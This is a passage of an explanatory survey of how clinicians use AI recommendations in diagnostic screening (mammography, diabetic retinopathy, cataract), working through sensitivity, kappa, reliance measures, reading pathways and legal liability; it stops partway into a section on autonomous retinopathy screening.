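# How clinicians use AI recommendations in diagnostic screening, and who answers for the decision

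## How an AI recommendation enters a screening decision, and how agreement is measured

Diagnostic screening means testing people without recognised symptoms to find those who need a fuller examination. Programmes look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, for breast cancer in X-ray images of the breast (mammograms), and for growths in the bowel with a camera. Since the 2010s, many have begun using software trained on large collections of labelled images. Usually a clinician still decides whether to send the person for further examination, a step generally called referral, or recall in breast screening. An AI recommendation is any output of the software intended to influence that decision, such as a risk score, a mark on the image, a diagnosis, or advice to refer.

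Researchers need to distinguish whether the AI agrees with clinicians from whether clinicians decide better when they see its output, because high agreement is weak evidence of better decisions. Both questions bear on who answers for a mistake: the clinician, the developer (the company that makes and sells the system) or the institution (the hospital, clinic or programme that buys and runs it).

### Why most positive screens are false

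*NHS screening explained*, the British government's guidance on its national programmes, compares a screening test to a sieve. Most people pass through. Those who remain have a higher chance of having the condition, and the programme offers them further investigation, where diagnosis begins. In *When is screening for cancer the right course of action* (2022), the World Health Organization tells policy-makers to expect false positives and false negatives from every test.

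Two numbers describe how a test errs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Take 10,000 people of whom 60 are ill, and a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| Cleared | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

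Of the 551 people with a positive result, 54 have the disease, about one in ten. In a hospital clinic where 3,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, the same test flags 2,700 of the ill patients and 350 healthy ones. Nearly nine in ten positives are true there because a larger share of the people tested are ill.

The figure of 60 in 10,000 is realistic for breast cancer. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) puts the typical yield of European programmes at about 50 cancers per 10,000 examinations. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women who had ordinary screening at 12 sites in Germany. When radiologists used AI, they recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000. Most recalled women did not have cancer, whether or not AI was used. The share who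 did was 17.9% with AI and 14.9% without it.

People, including doctors, are bad at this kind of reasoning. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which physicians, asked how likely a person with a positive result is to be ill, gave the test's sensitivity instead. A clinician who knows that a system is "90% sensitive" may therefore read its flag as a 90% chance of disease, when the chance in the example above is 10%. In that example, an override, meaning a decision that departs from the AI recommendation, is the right response to most flags. When the system clears someone, agreeing with it is right 9,443 times out of 9,449, so clinicians get almost no practice at spotting the six wrong clearances.

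### Where the recommendation comes in

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram. Most other countries use double reading, in which two clinicians read the same image. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), the second reader may or may not know the first reader's verdict, and a panel arbitrates when they disagree. An AI system can be added to either arrangement at several points.

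| Role of the AI | What happens | Who makes the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shown during reading | Marks or scores appear while the clinician examines the image | The clinician |
| Shown after a first reading | The clinician records a view, sees the output and may revise | The clinician, or a panel of senior readers |
| Second reader | The AI takes the place of one of two human readers | A human, if reader and AI disagree; if they agree, their joint verdict stands |
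| Triage | An AI score sets how many clinicians read the image, or how soon | Clinicians, for every image they read; the system, for any image it clears or recalls alone |
| Autonomous | The system issues the result and no clinician reads the image | The system |

Small changes in the rules considerably alter how much influence the AI and the human readers each have over the decision. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the British GEMINI study, in which the AI's recommendation was used only after the human readers had reached a decision. Two people read each mammogram, and a third settled any discrepancy, all without seeing the AI's output. Only if they had decided against recall and the AI recommended it did the case go to two or three senior readers, who saw the regions the software had marked and made the final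 decision. This design allows the AI to add recalls to those the first readers chose, but not to remove any.

An AI can act as the second reader in breast screening. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) tested the common version, in which the AI's decision counts as the second reading if it matches the first reader's, and a second human reads the case if it does not. The study also tested a more cautious version, in which the AI replaces the second reader only when both the AI and the first reader decide against recall.

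Replacing one human reader with AI reduces initial reading but can increase arbitration. Sossavi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations, most of them simulations on past images. Replacing one reader generally halved the initial reads, but the number of cases for arbitration rose by 270% in one simulation and by 305% in another. Arbitration does not always increase, and a prospective Swedish study recorded a 21% fall. The change depends largely on the score at which the AI counts an image as positive. Some simulations dropped the arbiter and recalled every woman flagged by either the reader or the AI, so an AI flag alone was enough for a recall. In a German simulation, this raised the recall rate from 13.4% to as much as 25.4%.

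"Triage" covers a wider range of arrangements than the other labels. In the mildest form, used in the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI score only determines whether one or two radiologists read the image. Other schemes amount to autonomous screening for some women, because the AI clears the lowest-risk examinations by itself, roughly 20% to 70% of all examinations in the studies that Sossavi and colleagues collected. In some schemes, the AI also recalls the highest-risk women without a human decision.

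In *Rerouting Eye Care*, Poschkamp, Ong and colleagues (2026) classify AI screening pathways by whether a human sees every case. They call a pathway semiautomated if an AI grades each image first and a person then reviews it. A pathway is fully autonomous if the AI alone decides who goes on to a doctor, as some systems for diabetic eye disease do. They want developers to state which use they intend, because it affects both the error rates a programme can accept and the legal responsibility. A system whose output a clinician sees before deciding is usually called "assistive AI".

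### Agreement, accuracy and chance

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires knowing who has the disease. The best available way to determine this is called the reference standard. In screening, it is hard to obtain for people who test negative, since doctors don't biopsy women with normal mammograms. Programmes instead wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Only seven of the 13 studies in Sossavi and colleagues' review had linked negative screens to a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers found by screening, so their totals left out any that screening had missed.

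Many studies take a shortcut and use the clinicians' own verdict as the reference standard. Accuracy then means agreement with clinicians, and whenever the two differ the AI is wrong by definition. A study from the rural midwest of China shows what such a comparison can and cannot reveal. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical evaluation of AI-assisted screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural areas*, screened people with diabetes in two counties of Changzhi city for retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the vessels of the retina. Two ophthalmologists, each with more than ten years' experience, graded every eye independently, and a senior colleague settled their differences. A commercial system, EyeWisdom, graded the same photographs on the same five-step scale. It could not read 577 of the 7,431 eyes, 96 of which the ophthalmologists could. That left 6,854:

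| Ophthalmologists' grade | AI: none | AI: mild | AI: moderate | AI: severe | AI: proliferative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,005 | 237 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 5,295 |
| Mild | 99 | 265 | 53 | 2 | 3 | 422 |
| Moderate | 151 | 235 | 247 | 3 | 5 | 641 |
| Severe | 47 | 59 | 242 | 47 | 9 | 404 |
| Proliferative | 8 | 7 | 24 | 22 | 31 | 92 |
| Total | 5,310 | 803 | 619 | 74 | 48 | 6,854 |

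The two gave the same grade to the 5,595 eyes on the diagonal, or 81.6% of the total. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most of these eyes are healthy, and two graders who usually answer "none" will often agree even without looking at the photographs. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, a grader who cleared everybody would be right 99.4% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides what is left by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

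kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Multiplying the two graders' shares for each grade and adding the products gives chance agreement. The ophthalmologists graded 5,295 of 6,854 eyes "none" and the AI graded 5,310 "none", so by chance they would agree on "none" in 0.773 × 0.775, or about 59.9%, of eyes. The other four grades add only 0.7, 0.8, 0.06 and 0.01 percentage points, which brings chance agreement to 61.5%. Observed agreement was 81.6%, so kappa is (0.816 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615), or about 0.52. This is moderate on the scale that Hao and colleagues adopted, where the moderate range is 0.40 to 0.75.

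The abstract reports a kappa of 0.752, just inside the paper's range for good agreement, alongside the 81.6%, but the two figures come from different tables. The kappa comes from a simpler comparison, any retinopathy against none, where raw agreement is 91.3%. Sensitivity in that comparison works out at 80.4% (1,254 of 1,559 diseased eyes) and specificity at 94.5%; the developer had claimed more than 93% for both. The abstract's 81.2% is actually the share of AI positives that the ophthalmologists confirmed.

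Neither kappa exposes the most worrying part of the table. The ophthalmologists graded 496 eyes as severe or proliferative, the stages that threaten sight most. The AI graded 55 of these as free of disease and another 66 as mild. Kappa counts a miss of four grades exactly like a miss of one, unless the analyst adds weights, and 55 eyes out of 6,854 hardly move it. The line that matters for treatment lies at moderate disease: below it, Hao and colleagues note, a patient needs only blood-sugar control and follow-up. On the ophthalmologists' grades 1,137 eyes lay at or above that line, and the AI placed 630 of them there, or 55%. The paper calls the agreement on this comparison satisfactory, at a kappa of 0.621, which is a generous description of a screening tool that put almost half the eyes in need of treatment on the wrong side of the line. (A patient has two eyes, so some of those people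 would have reached a doctor through the other one.)

Agreement on whether any retinopathy was present also varied by place. Kappa was 0.907 in Licheng county and 0.673 in Lucheng, although both used the same camera model and software. Hao and colleagues suggest that differences between the two populations explain the gap, and they trace many individual errors to poor images. Whatever the cause, a programme cannot assume that its agreement will match another district's.

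### When the clinician and the AI differ

The ophthalmologists in Changzhi graded without the AI's help, so the study cannot show whether AI recommendations would have improved or worsened their decisions. An experiment to test this must record the clinician's initial judgment of each image, then the AI recommendation, then the clinician's final decision. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) built a measure on this sequence in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and it has since become common in research on AI-assisted decisions.

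The measure applies where clinician and AI differ at first and one of them is right. Under-reliance means keeping a wrong initial answer when the AI is right, and over-reliance means giving up a right one when the AI is wrong. The measure excludes cases of initial agreement because, as von Felten and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or already held the same view. An older method counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake unaided. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found the older method in ten of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Twenty of the 22 tested novices rather than people who knew the field.

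In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and trainees at a hospital in Seoul to classify 100 still images of the eardrum as showing one of two kinds of middle-ear disease or neither. Three months later, the clinicians saw the same images in a new order, this time with the AI's diagnosis. This reader study used hospital images and did not examine screening, but it is useful here because it records so completely what the clinicians did.

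Thirteen clinicians each assessed 100 images, giving 1,300 assessments. In 499 of them, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of those cases (79.2%) and were right in 379. They rejected the AI's advice in the other 104 and were right in 33. Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

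Yi and colleagues do not sort the disagreements into the four outcomes, but the counts below can be calculated from their totals with little uncertainty. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images, and the clinicians' first answers were right 833 times. Another 5 to 15 disagreements fit none of the four outcomes because there were three possible diagnoses, and the clinician and the AI gave different wrong answers.

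| First view | AI | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Rightly changed | 379 |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | 64 to 69 |
| Right | Wrong | Rightly kept own view | 28 to 33 |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | 13 |

The clinicians followed correct AI advice in about 85% of the cases where they needed it. When they had the right answer and the AI gave wrong advice, they kept their answer about 70% of the time. The second percentage is uncertain because the AI erred on only five images.

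Only 13 of the 46 lost answers began as disagreements with the AI. In the other 33, the AI gave the same correct answer as the clinician's first reading, but the clinician still gave a different answer three months later. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary inconsistency of a reader over time. The same inconsistency, rather than the software, may explain some of the 384 corrections. Every clinician also did the unaided reading first, so learning and memory may account for part of the gain.

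Clinicians' responses to the AI varied with experience. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its diagnosis 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. When junior residents rejected it, they were right only 17% of the time, compared with 42% for professors and 47% for senior residents. Yet it was the professors who, after seeing the AI's output, more often diagnosed fluid behind the eardrum in ears that had none. The paper connects this with automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants.

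Clinicians' overall accuracy rose from 64% to 90%, still below the 95% that the AI reached alone, so a clinician who copied every AI answer would have beaten the group's average. That result does not justify copying the AI in screening. The Seoul images included no entirely normal ears and only cases on which two experts had agreed, and when clinician and AI differed, the AI was right about nine times in ten. In a screening programme, a flag can be wrong about nine times in ten. The acceptance rate alone, 79.2% in this case, therefore cannot show whether clinicians trust the AI too much, because that depends on how often the advice they accept is right.

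The AI's role also limits what anyone can measure. If its marks appear during the reading, the clinician never records an unaided judgment, so neither researchers nor a court can determine whether the AI changed the clinician's mind.

### Three routes to legal responsibility

Accountability means having to answer for a decision, while liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm it caused. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026) distinguishes the liability of health professionals, of the institutions that deploy a system, and of its developers. How liability is divided among them depends partly on the AI's role. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) would hold the developer liable when an autonomous tool errs despite correct use, and the clinician liable when the tool is assistive, but it notes that the law has no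 definitive answer yet.

Clinician negligence is conduct that falls below the standard of care, which is what the law expects of a reasonable clinician. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* (2025) lists duty, breach, causation and loss as the elements a patient must prove. Japan's health ministry has treated AI as only a tool since 2018 and leaves final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (2026).

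A hospital can be responsible for the negligence of its staff, under a rule known as vicarious liability. It can also be responsible for its own failures in buying, configuring or supervising the system.

Product liability is a maker's duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), a white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, lists biased training data as a possible source of defects. It adds that a developer may be liable for failing to warn users that a system has not been validated for certain patients.

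## Cataract: the CC-Cruiser trial and the screening systems that followed

Cataract is a clouding of the lens, the clear disc behind the pupil that focuses light onto the retina. The only treatment is surgery to replace the lens with an artificial one. *Detecting visually significant cataract using retinal photograph-based deep learning* (Tham, Goh and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 94 million people aged 50 or over had low vision or blindness from cataract in 2020.

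Many people with cataract have never been diagnosed. In one Asian population that Tham and colleagues cite, up to 68.8% of older adults whose cataracts seriously impaired their sight did not know they had the condition. Diagnosis normally requires an ophthalmologist with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light. *Evaluation of the Clinical Impact of a Smartphone Application for Cataract Detection* (Janti, Saluja and colleagues, 2024) reports that India has about 12,000 ophthalmologists and roughly 10 million people who are blind in both eyes, some 70% of them from cataract. Software that could find cataract in an ordinary photograph would let a nurse or technician decide who should travel to an eye doctor.

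Ophthalmologists grade a cataract by how cloudy the lens is and where the clouding lies. A nuclear cataract affects the centre of the lens, a cortical one the outer layers, and a posterior subcapsular one the back surface. The international scale for adults is the Lens Opacities Classification System III (LOCS III). *Artificial intelligence applications facilitate decision-making in cataract surgery for highly myopic patients* (Su, He and colleagues, 2025) uses it to score nuclear cataracts from 1.0 to 6.0 by colour and the other two types from 1.0 to 5.0 by transparency.

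The grade alone is not enough to decide whether someone needs an operation, because some people with cloudy lenses still see well enough. Tham and colleagues therefore count a cataract as visually significant only if the person's vision is worse than 20/60 with the best possible glasses, meaning they must stand closer than 20 feet to read what someone with normal sight can read at 60 feet.

Cataract is rarer in children than in adults, but more urgent. If a young child's eye never delivers a clear image, the brain may not learn to use that eye, and the sight loss can be permanent even after surgery. *Application of artificial intelligence in cataract management* attributes 5–20% of childhood blindness worldwide to cataract, and notes that children who live far from a specialist centre are often diagnosed late.

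### CC-Cruiser against senior consultants

A team at the Zhongshan Ophthalmic Center of Sun Yat-sen University, in southern China, built CC-Cruiser for childhood cataract. The system uses a slit-lamp photograph to decide whether the lens has a cataract, grade the cataract without LOCS III, and recommend a treatment. *Improving the Generalizability of Infantile Cataracts Detection* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2021), from the same team, describes three either/or grades. The clouding is extensive if it covers more than half of the pupil, dense if it blocks the light completely, and central if it fully covers the line of sight.

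Early results were excellent. When the developers introduced the full platform in 2017, they reported that it did as well as individual ophthalmologists in tests that included a multi-hospital clinical trial. *Deep learning-driven approach for cataract management* (Lu, Ba and colleagues, 2025) gives an average accuracy of 97.07% in distinguishing lenses with cataract from normal ones. For that figure, however, the developers trained and tested the software only on photographs from the Zhongshan centre, 886 in all. In each round, they trained it on four-fifths of the photographs and tested it on the remaining fifth, until every photograph had been in a test.

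Between August 2017 and May 2018, the team tested CC-Cruiser in a randomised trial at five eye clinics in different parts of China. Lin, Li and colleagues (2019) report the results in *Diagnostic Efficacy and Therapeutic Decision-making Capacity of an Artificial Intelligence Platform*. The trial enrolled 350 children aged 14 or under who had no definite diagnosis of cataract and had never had eye surgery. Half received a diagnosis and treatment recommendation from CC-Cruiser, and the other half from a senior consultant with more than five years' experience in children's eye care. Cataract experts, who did not know which group each child was in, supplied the reference standard.

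| | CC-Cruiser | Senior consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.4% | 99.1% |
| Correct treatment decision | 70.8% | 96.7% |
| Mean time to a diagnosis | 2.79 minutes | 8.53 minutes |

Each group contributed 350 eyes, so the diagnosis rates mean that CC-Cruiser made 44 errors and the consultants made three. CC-Cruiser's treatment decisions were wrong nearly three times in ten.

The AI was about three times as fast, saving roughly nine and a half hours of waiting or consulting time per 100 children, but it made about 12 more wrong diagnoses per 100 eyes. Patients rated the service highly, especially its speed, but a family leaving the clinic has no way of knowing if the diagnosis was wrong.

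Lin and colleagues' trial put the AI in the place of a consultant, and no consultant saw its output before deciding. The trial therefore did not test their conclusion that CC-Cruiser is already able to assist doctors. Consultants who saw the output might have corrected most of the AI's 44 errors, or abandoned some of their own correct diagnoses. Much of the time saving would also disappear, since the consultant would still have to examine the child.

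The children in the trial had come to eye clinics, where cataract was common, so they also differed from a screening population. Of the 757 photographs the team collected over the same months at the four clinics outside Zhongshan, 421 showed a cataract. The disease is much rarer among children in general, so a far larger share of positive results would be false.

### Why the accuracy fell outside the home hospital

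Jiang and colleagues investigated what had gone wrong. Before CC-Cruiser can assess a lens, it has to find it in the photograph and exclude the iris, eyelids and lashes. The original software did this by looking for a circle. Jiang and colleagues compared the areas it selected with areas that ophthalmologists had marked by hand. They divided the overlap by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match would score 1. The software scored 0.90 on normal lenses but only 0.81 on lenses with cataract, the condition CC-Cruiser was meant to detect. A neural network trained to find the lens raised the scores to 0.94 and 0.91.

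The training photographs were the other problem. Jiang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the 757 photographs from the other clinics for testing. They then trained the improved system both on the Zhongshan photographs alone and with the remaining outside photographs added in stages.

| Task | Accuracy, Zhongshan photographs only | Accuracy, outside photographs added |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract or no cataract | 94.7% | 97.4% |
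| Area of clouding | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Density | 85.5% | 92.8% |
| Location | 84.3% | 91.6% |

Normal lenses look much alike wherever they are photographed, which is why detection stayed fairly accurate. Cataracts and photographs of them vary more, so grading was less accurate. Grading errors may also help explain why CC-Cruiser did so much worse on treatment than on diagnosis in the trial. If errors in the three grades were independent, a system with the accuracies in the middle column would get all three right for only about 61% of eyes with cataract.

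The repair is less complete than the right-hand column makes it look. The added photographs came from the same four clinics as the test photographs, so the gain does not show how well the system would work at a new clinic. The 757 photographs came from only 433 children, and the random split may have put one of a child's eyes in the training set and the other in the test set. The team also excluded poor photographs, which a working clinic cannot always do.

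*AI power improves cataract test tool for babies*, from Cambridge University Hospitals, describes DIvO, a British study of newborns in which AI has a much smaller role. Midwives at 30 hospitals will examine more than 140,000 babies with both a digital camera and the traditional hand-held ophthalmoscope. The AI that engineers are developing for the camera will only show the midwife whether a photograph is good enough to use. Full results are not due until 2027.

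### Finding cataract in retinal photographs

Tham and colleagues addressed the shortage of slit lamps differently, by looking for cataract in retinal photographs. Community programmes already take these photographs to check for diabetic eye disease, and a cloudy lens makes them hazy. A system that could detect cataract from this haze would let those programmes screen for cataract without new equipment.

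Earlier systems of this kind looked for any cataract, which would send many people with mild clouding to hospital years before they needed surgery. Tham and colleagues trained theirs to find only visually significant cataract, using photographs from a population study of Malay adults in Singapore. They tested it first on other people from that study, then on three populations not used in training (external validation). The last column below is calculated from the published sensitivity, specificity and number of diseased eyes.

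| Test population | Eyes | With visually significant cataract | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Malay (internal) | 1,692 | 72 | 95.7% | 89.0% | 28% |
| Singapore Chinese | 5,747 | 141 | 96.0% | 88.1% | 17% |
| Singapore Indian | 5,626 | 138 | 94.2% | 90.3% | 20% |
| Beijing | 4,632 | 48 | 88.8% | 81.1% | 5% |

The system's performance held up much better in new settings than CC-Cruiser's had, at least within Singapore. The weaker result in Beijing may be partly because graders there used a different cataract scale to set the reference standard. That result is also imprecise because the sample included only 48 diseased eyes.

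In all four populations, most flags were false alarms, but these errors were fairly mild. Of the 178 false alarms in the internal test, 168 came from photographs that a cataract had made hazy, in people who could still see better than the threshold. A reading chart would identify most of these false alarms. The system missed three diseased eyes in that test, all with early posterior subcapsular cataract. Lu and colleagues describe the same weakness in several other systems.

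Tham and colleagues also compared the AI with four ophthalmologists on 186 eyes. When both used only retinal photographs, the AI detected 93.3% of the visually significant cataracts and the ophthalmologists detected between 29.2% and 93.3%. When the ophthalmologists judged the same eyes again with slit-lamp photographs added, they detected between 51.7% and 96.6%. The best of the four made slightly more errors than the AI in both rounds, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

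This comparison favors the AI. The four had to work from photographs, while an ophthalmologist in a clinic examines the living eye and measures the patient's vision, which was half of the definition they had to match. Nearly half of the 186 eyes in the sample also had visually significant cataract, compared with about one in 40 in the full Singapore groups they came from. The AI wrongly flagged one of the sample's 97 eyes without it, but 10 to 12 in every hundred in the full groups. Either the sample was easier or the AI used a different cut-off.

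The difficulty of detecting cataracts depends heavily on what counts as a case. *A deep network DeepOpacityNet for detection of cataracts from color fundus photographs* (2023) describes a system that looked for any cataract in photographs from an American eye-disease study. It was right only 66% of the time. On a subset of 100 photographs, it reached 75%, while the best of three ophthalmologists reached 67%. Mild clouding is evidently hard for both people and software to detect in a photograph of the retina.

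### Smartphones at AIIMS Bibinagar

At the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in Bibinagar, near Hyderabad, Janti and colleagues tested a cataract app that runs on a phone and needs no specialised retinal camera. The user photographs each eye with the flash on, and the app classifies the lens as cataract or normal, counting an artificial lens as normal. The app is intended for nurses and other health workers without training in eye care. However, two trained optometrists took the photographs in the study, so it does not show how good a nurse's pictures would be.

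The 495 patients, all over 45, were attending the hospital's eye clinic. Ophthalmologists examined every one of them with a slit lamp, and their diagnosis served as the reference standard:

| | Ophthalmologists: cataract | Ophthalmologists: no cataract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App: cataract | 485 | 46 | 531 |
| App: no cataract | 57 | 402 | 459 |
| Total | 542 | 448 | 990 |

Sensitivity was 89.5% and specificity 89.7%. (The paper's headline accuracy is 90.01%, but these counts give 89.6%, the figure in its results table.) When the app reported a cataract, it was right 91% of the time, but only because 55% of the eyes had one. In a village where 10% of eyes have a cataract, the same error rates would make about half of the app's positive results wrong.

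The study's title mentions "clinical impact", but it measured agreement between the app and the ophthalmologists. Every patient saw an ophthalmologist whatever the app reported, so the app did not affect anyone's care. It is still unknown whether the app would get more people to surgery or just fill the clinic with people who do not need surgery.

Jukić, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, reviewed research published up to March 2025 and graded each system by how close it had come to proven use. Their scale runs from a technical demonstration (level 1) through testing on outside populations (level 3) and on new patients in a clinic (level 4) to routine use with evidence that it improves the work or the patients' health (level 5). They put Tham and colleagues' system at level 3 and the AIIMS app at level 4, and list the lack of evidence about referrals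 among the main limitations of both. None of the detection systems they graded reached level 5.

A level 4 study is not necessarily stronger than a level 3 one. The AIIMS study used new patients, but they all came from one hospital and had a very high rate of disease. Tham and colleagues used existing photographs, but the 16,005 eyes in their external tests came from general populations, so their results are a better guide to the false alarms a screening programme should expect.

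### AVIRI: an optometrist for the positive cases only

A randomised trial at a public clinic in Singapore should supply some of the missing evidence on referrals. It tests AVIRI, a system that checks retinal photographs for signs of any disease that impairs vision, including cataract, glaucoma and damage from diabetes. Chen, Koh and colleagues (2026) describe the plan in *Evaluation of a Community-Based AI-Assisted Visual Impairment Screening Model*. They planned to recruit 1,000 people aged 50 or over and randomise the expected 500 or so whose vision on arrival was worse than 6/12 (20/40 in American notation).

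In the traditional arm, an optometrist carries out tests, including a slit-lamp examination, and decides whether to refer the person. In the AI arm, AVIRI analyses the retinal photographs on the spot. If it finds signs of disease, the photographs and its report go to an optometrist elsewhere, who makes the final decision. If it finds none, no optometrist assesses the photographs for disease.

The optometrist can therefore remove AVIRI's false alarms but cannot recover the cases it misses. This means the Singapore pathway's sensitivity cannot exceed the AI's, and it falls further each time the optometrist rejects a true case. In the British GEMINI study, by contrast, the AI could only add recalls.

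AVIRI's score for separating diseased from healthy eyes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, fell from 0.942 in the original research to 0.853 on 421 photographs from a community setting, even after the team had adapted the system to them. At a sensitivity of 80%, its specificity on those photographs was 68.8%.

Suppose 250 people enter the AI arm and half have an eye disease, since Chen and colleagues attribute about half of visual impairment in Singapore to disease and the rest to the need for glasses. At those error rates, AVIRI would flag 100 of the 125 people with disease and 39 of the 125 without. The optometrist would review these 139 cases and could discard the 39 false positives. The other 25 people with disease would go home without a referral.

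The trial will at least count such misses, because three ophthalmologists review the findings for every randomised participant without knowing which arm the person was in. A clinic that adopted the same pathway would have no such panel, and would learn of a missed case only if the person came back with worse sight.

The design also divides responsibility unusually. When AVIRI flags someone, an optometrist decides whether to refer them and can answer for that decision, but when it clears someone, the system has in effect issued the result alone. A patient with a missed cataract could hardly accuse an optometrist of misjudging photographs that no optometrist had assessed for disease, and would more naturally complain about the clinic that chose the pathway or about the developer.

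Chen and colleagues expected to finish the study by March 2026 and begin the analysis in April. The results do not appear to be public as of October 2026. A copy of the trial's registry entry on Tundra Space, a website that lists clinical trials, gives an enrolment of 400 instead of 1,000. If fewer people than planned entered the randomised comparison, it may be too small to detect the ten-point difference in accuracy that Chen and colleagues designed it to find.

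### Surgery for highly myopic eyes: the same score, different mistakes

Su and colleagues studied a decision that comes after screening: what operation, if any, to recommend for a person with both cataract and severe short sight. Such eyes often also have a damaged retina, so removing the cataract may not restore much vision. The AI grades the cataract, predicts how well the eye would see after surgery, and recommends no surgery, cataract surgery, retinal surgery, or both operations together. Two experts set the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements. Three doctors of different seniority made the same decisions without seeing the AI's output.

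The system came from a hospital in Shanghai. On 55 eyes from a hospital in Wuhan, the AI and the senior doctor each matched the experts 45 times, or 81.8%. The experts chose cataract surgery alone for 38 of the eyes. Su and colleagues call the other 17 special cases.

| Eyes from Wuhan | AI | Senior doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract surgery alone was right (38) | 36 (94.7%) | 32 (84.2%) |
| Special cases (17) | 9 (52.9%) | 13 (76.5%) |
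| All (55) | 45 (81.8%) | 45 (81.8%) |

The equal totals conceal opposite errors. It follows from the published counts that all eight of the AI's mistakes on the special cases were of one kind: it recommended cataract surgery for eyes on which the experts would not have operated. The senior doctor did that at most once, but on six of the ordinary eyes chose something other than the cataract operation that the experts wanted. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure would have no warning that this AI leans towards operating. (Kappa actually favours the AI on the special cases, by 0.244 to 0.139, because it gives little credit for agreeing on a common answer, and no surgery was right for 15 of the 17.)

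Seventeen eyes is a very small sample, and the gap would have closed if four decisions had been different. In the Shanghai data, the AI also did better than the senior doctor overall (96.3% against 89.7%) but slightly worse on the special cases, where it got nine of 12 right and the doctor got ten.

The reference standard also has a weakness, because no agreed guidelines exist for deciding whether to operate, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. The study included only eyes with a record of vision four weeks after cataract surgery, so surgeons had operated on all 55 of the Wuhan eyes, including the 15 that the experts would have left alone. Disagreeing with the experts does not necessarily harm the patient, and the study does not report whether the patients whom the experts would have spared were worse off for having surgery.

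Screening involves a different decision but has the same problem, as when the AI in Changzhi missed severe retinopathy. Unusual cases are also when clinicians most need to know whether to override the AI.

### What clinicians do with the advice

None of these studies recorded clinicians' decisions about cataract both before and after they saw an AI recommendation. The consultants in the CC-Cruiser trial and the doctors in Su and colleagues' study never saw the AI's output. Tham and colleagues asked ophthalmologists to judge the same eyes twice, but gave them slit-lamp photographs for the second round rather than an AI recommendation.

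AVIRI comes closest, because the share of flagged people whom the optometrist declines to refer would give an override rate, and the ophthalmologists' panel could show how many of those overrides were right. But the optometrist sees the AI's report from the start and records no judgment made without it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, a 2026 review, finds few randomised trials of AI anywhere in eye care, and notes that most studies measure diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes. It describes one trial in diabetic eye disease in which clinicians' sensitivity improved with an AI's help. In cataract screening, a nurse who had to justify sending someone home on the advice of the AIIMS app could cite its sensitivity of 89.5%, but the study that produced that figure did not include any decisions by nurses.

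## Diabetic retinopathy: screening results issued without a clinician

AI has come closer to replacing the clinician's decision in diabetic retinopathy screening than in any other case in this survey. In the United States, a patient at a primary care clinic can receive a screening result from software alone.

The first signs of retinopathy are tiny bulges in the walls of the retina's small blood vessels. In the most advanced stage, proliferative retinopathy, abnormal new vessels grow and can bleed into the eye. The centre of the retina, called the macula, can also swell. This swelling is known as diabetic macular oedema. According to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, about 30% of people with diabetes have retinopathy.

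Treatment works best when it starts early. Screening can succeed without AI. England has had a national programme since 2003, in which trained people grade the photographs. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there, for the first time in at least five decades. The United States has no such programme, and fewer than two-thirds of American adults with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. Developers of autonomous AI hope to screen the others at the clinics where they already go for diabetes care.

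### From photograph to referral

The first autonomous system on the American market was IDx-DR, which its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells as LumineticsCore. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. Within seconds, one part of the software reports whether the photographs are good enough and, if not, whether the problem is image quality or the area covered. If repeated attempts fail, the system advises the operator to widen the pupils with drops.

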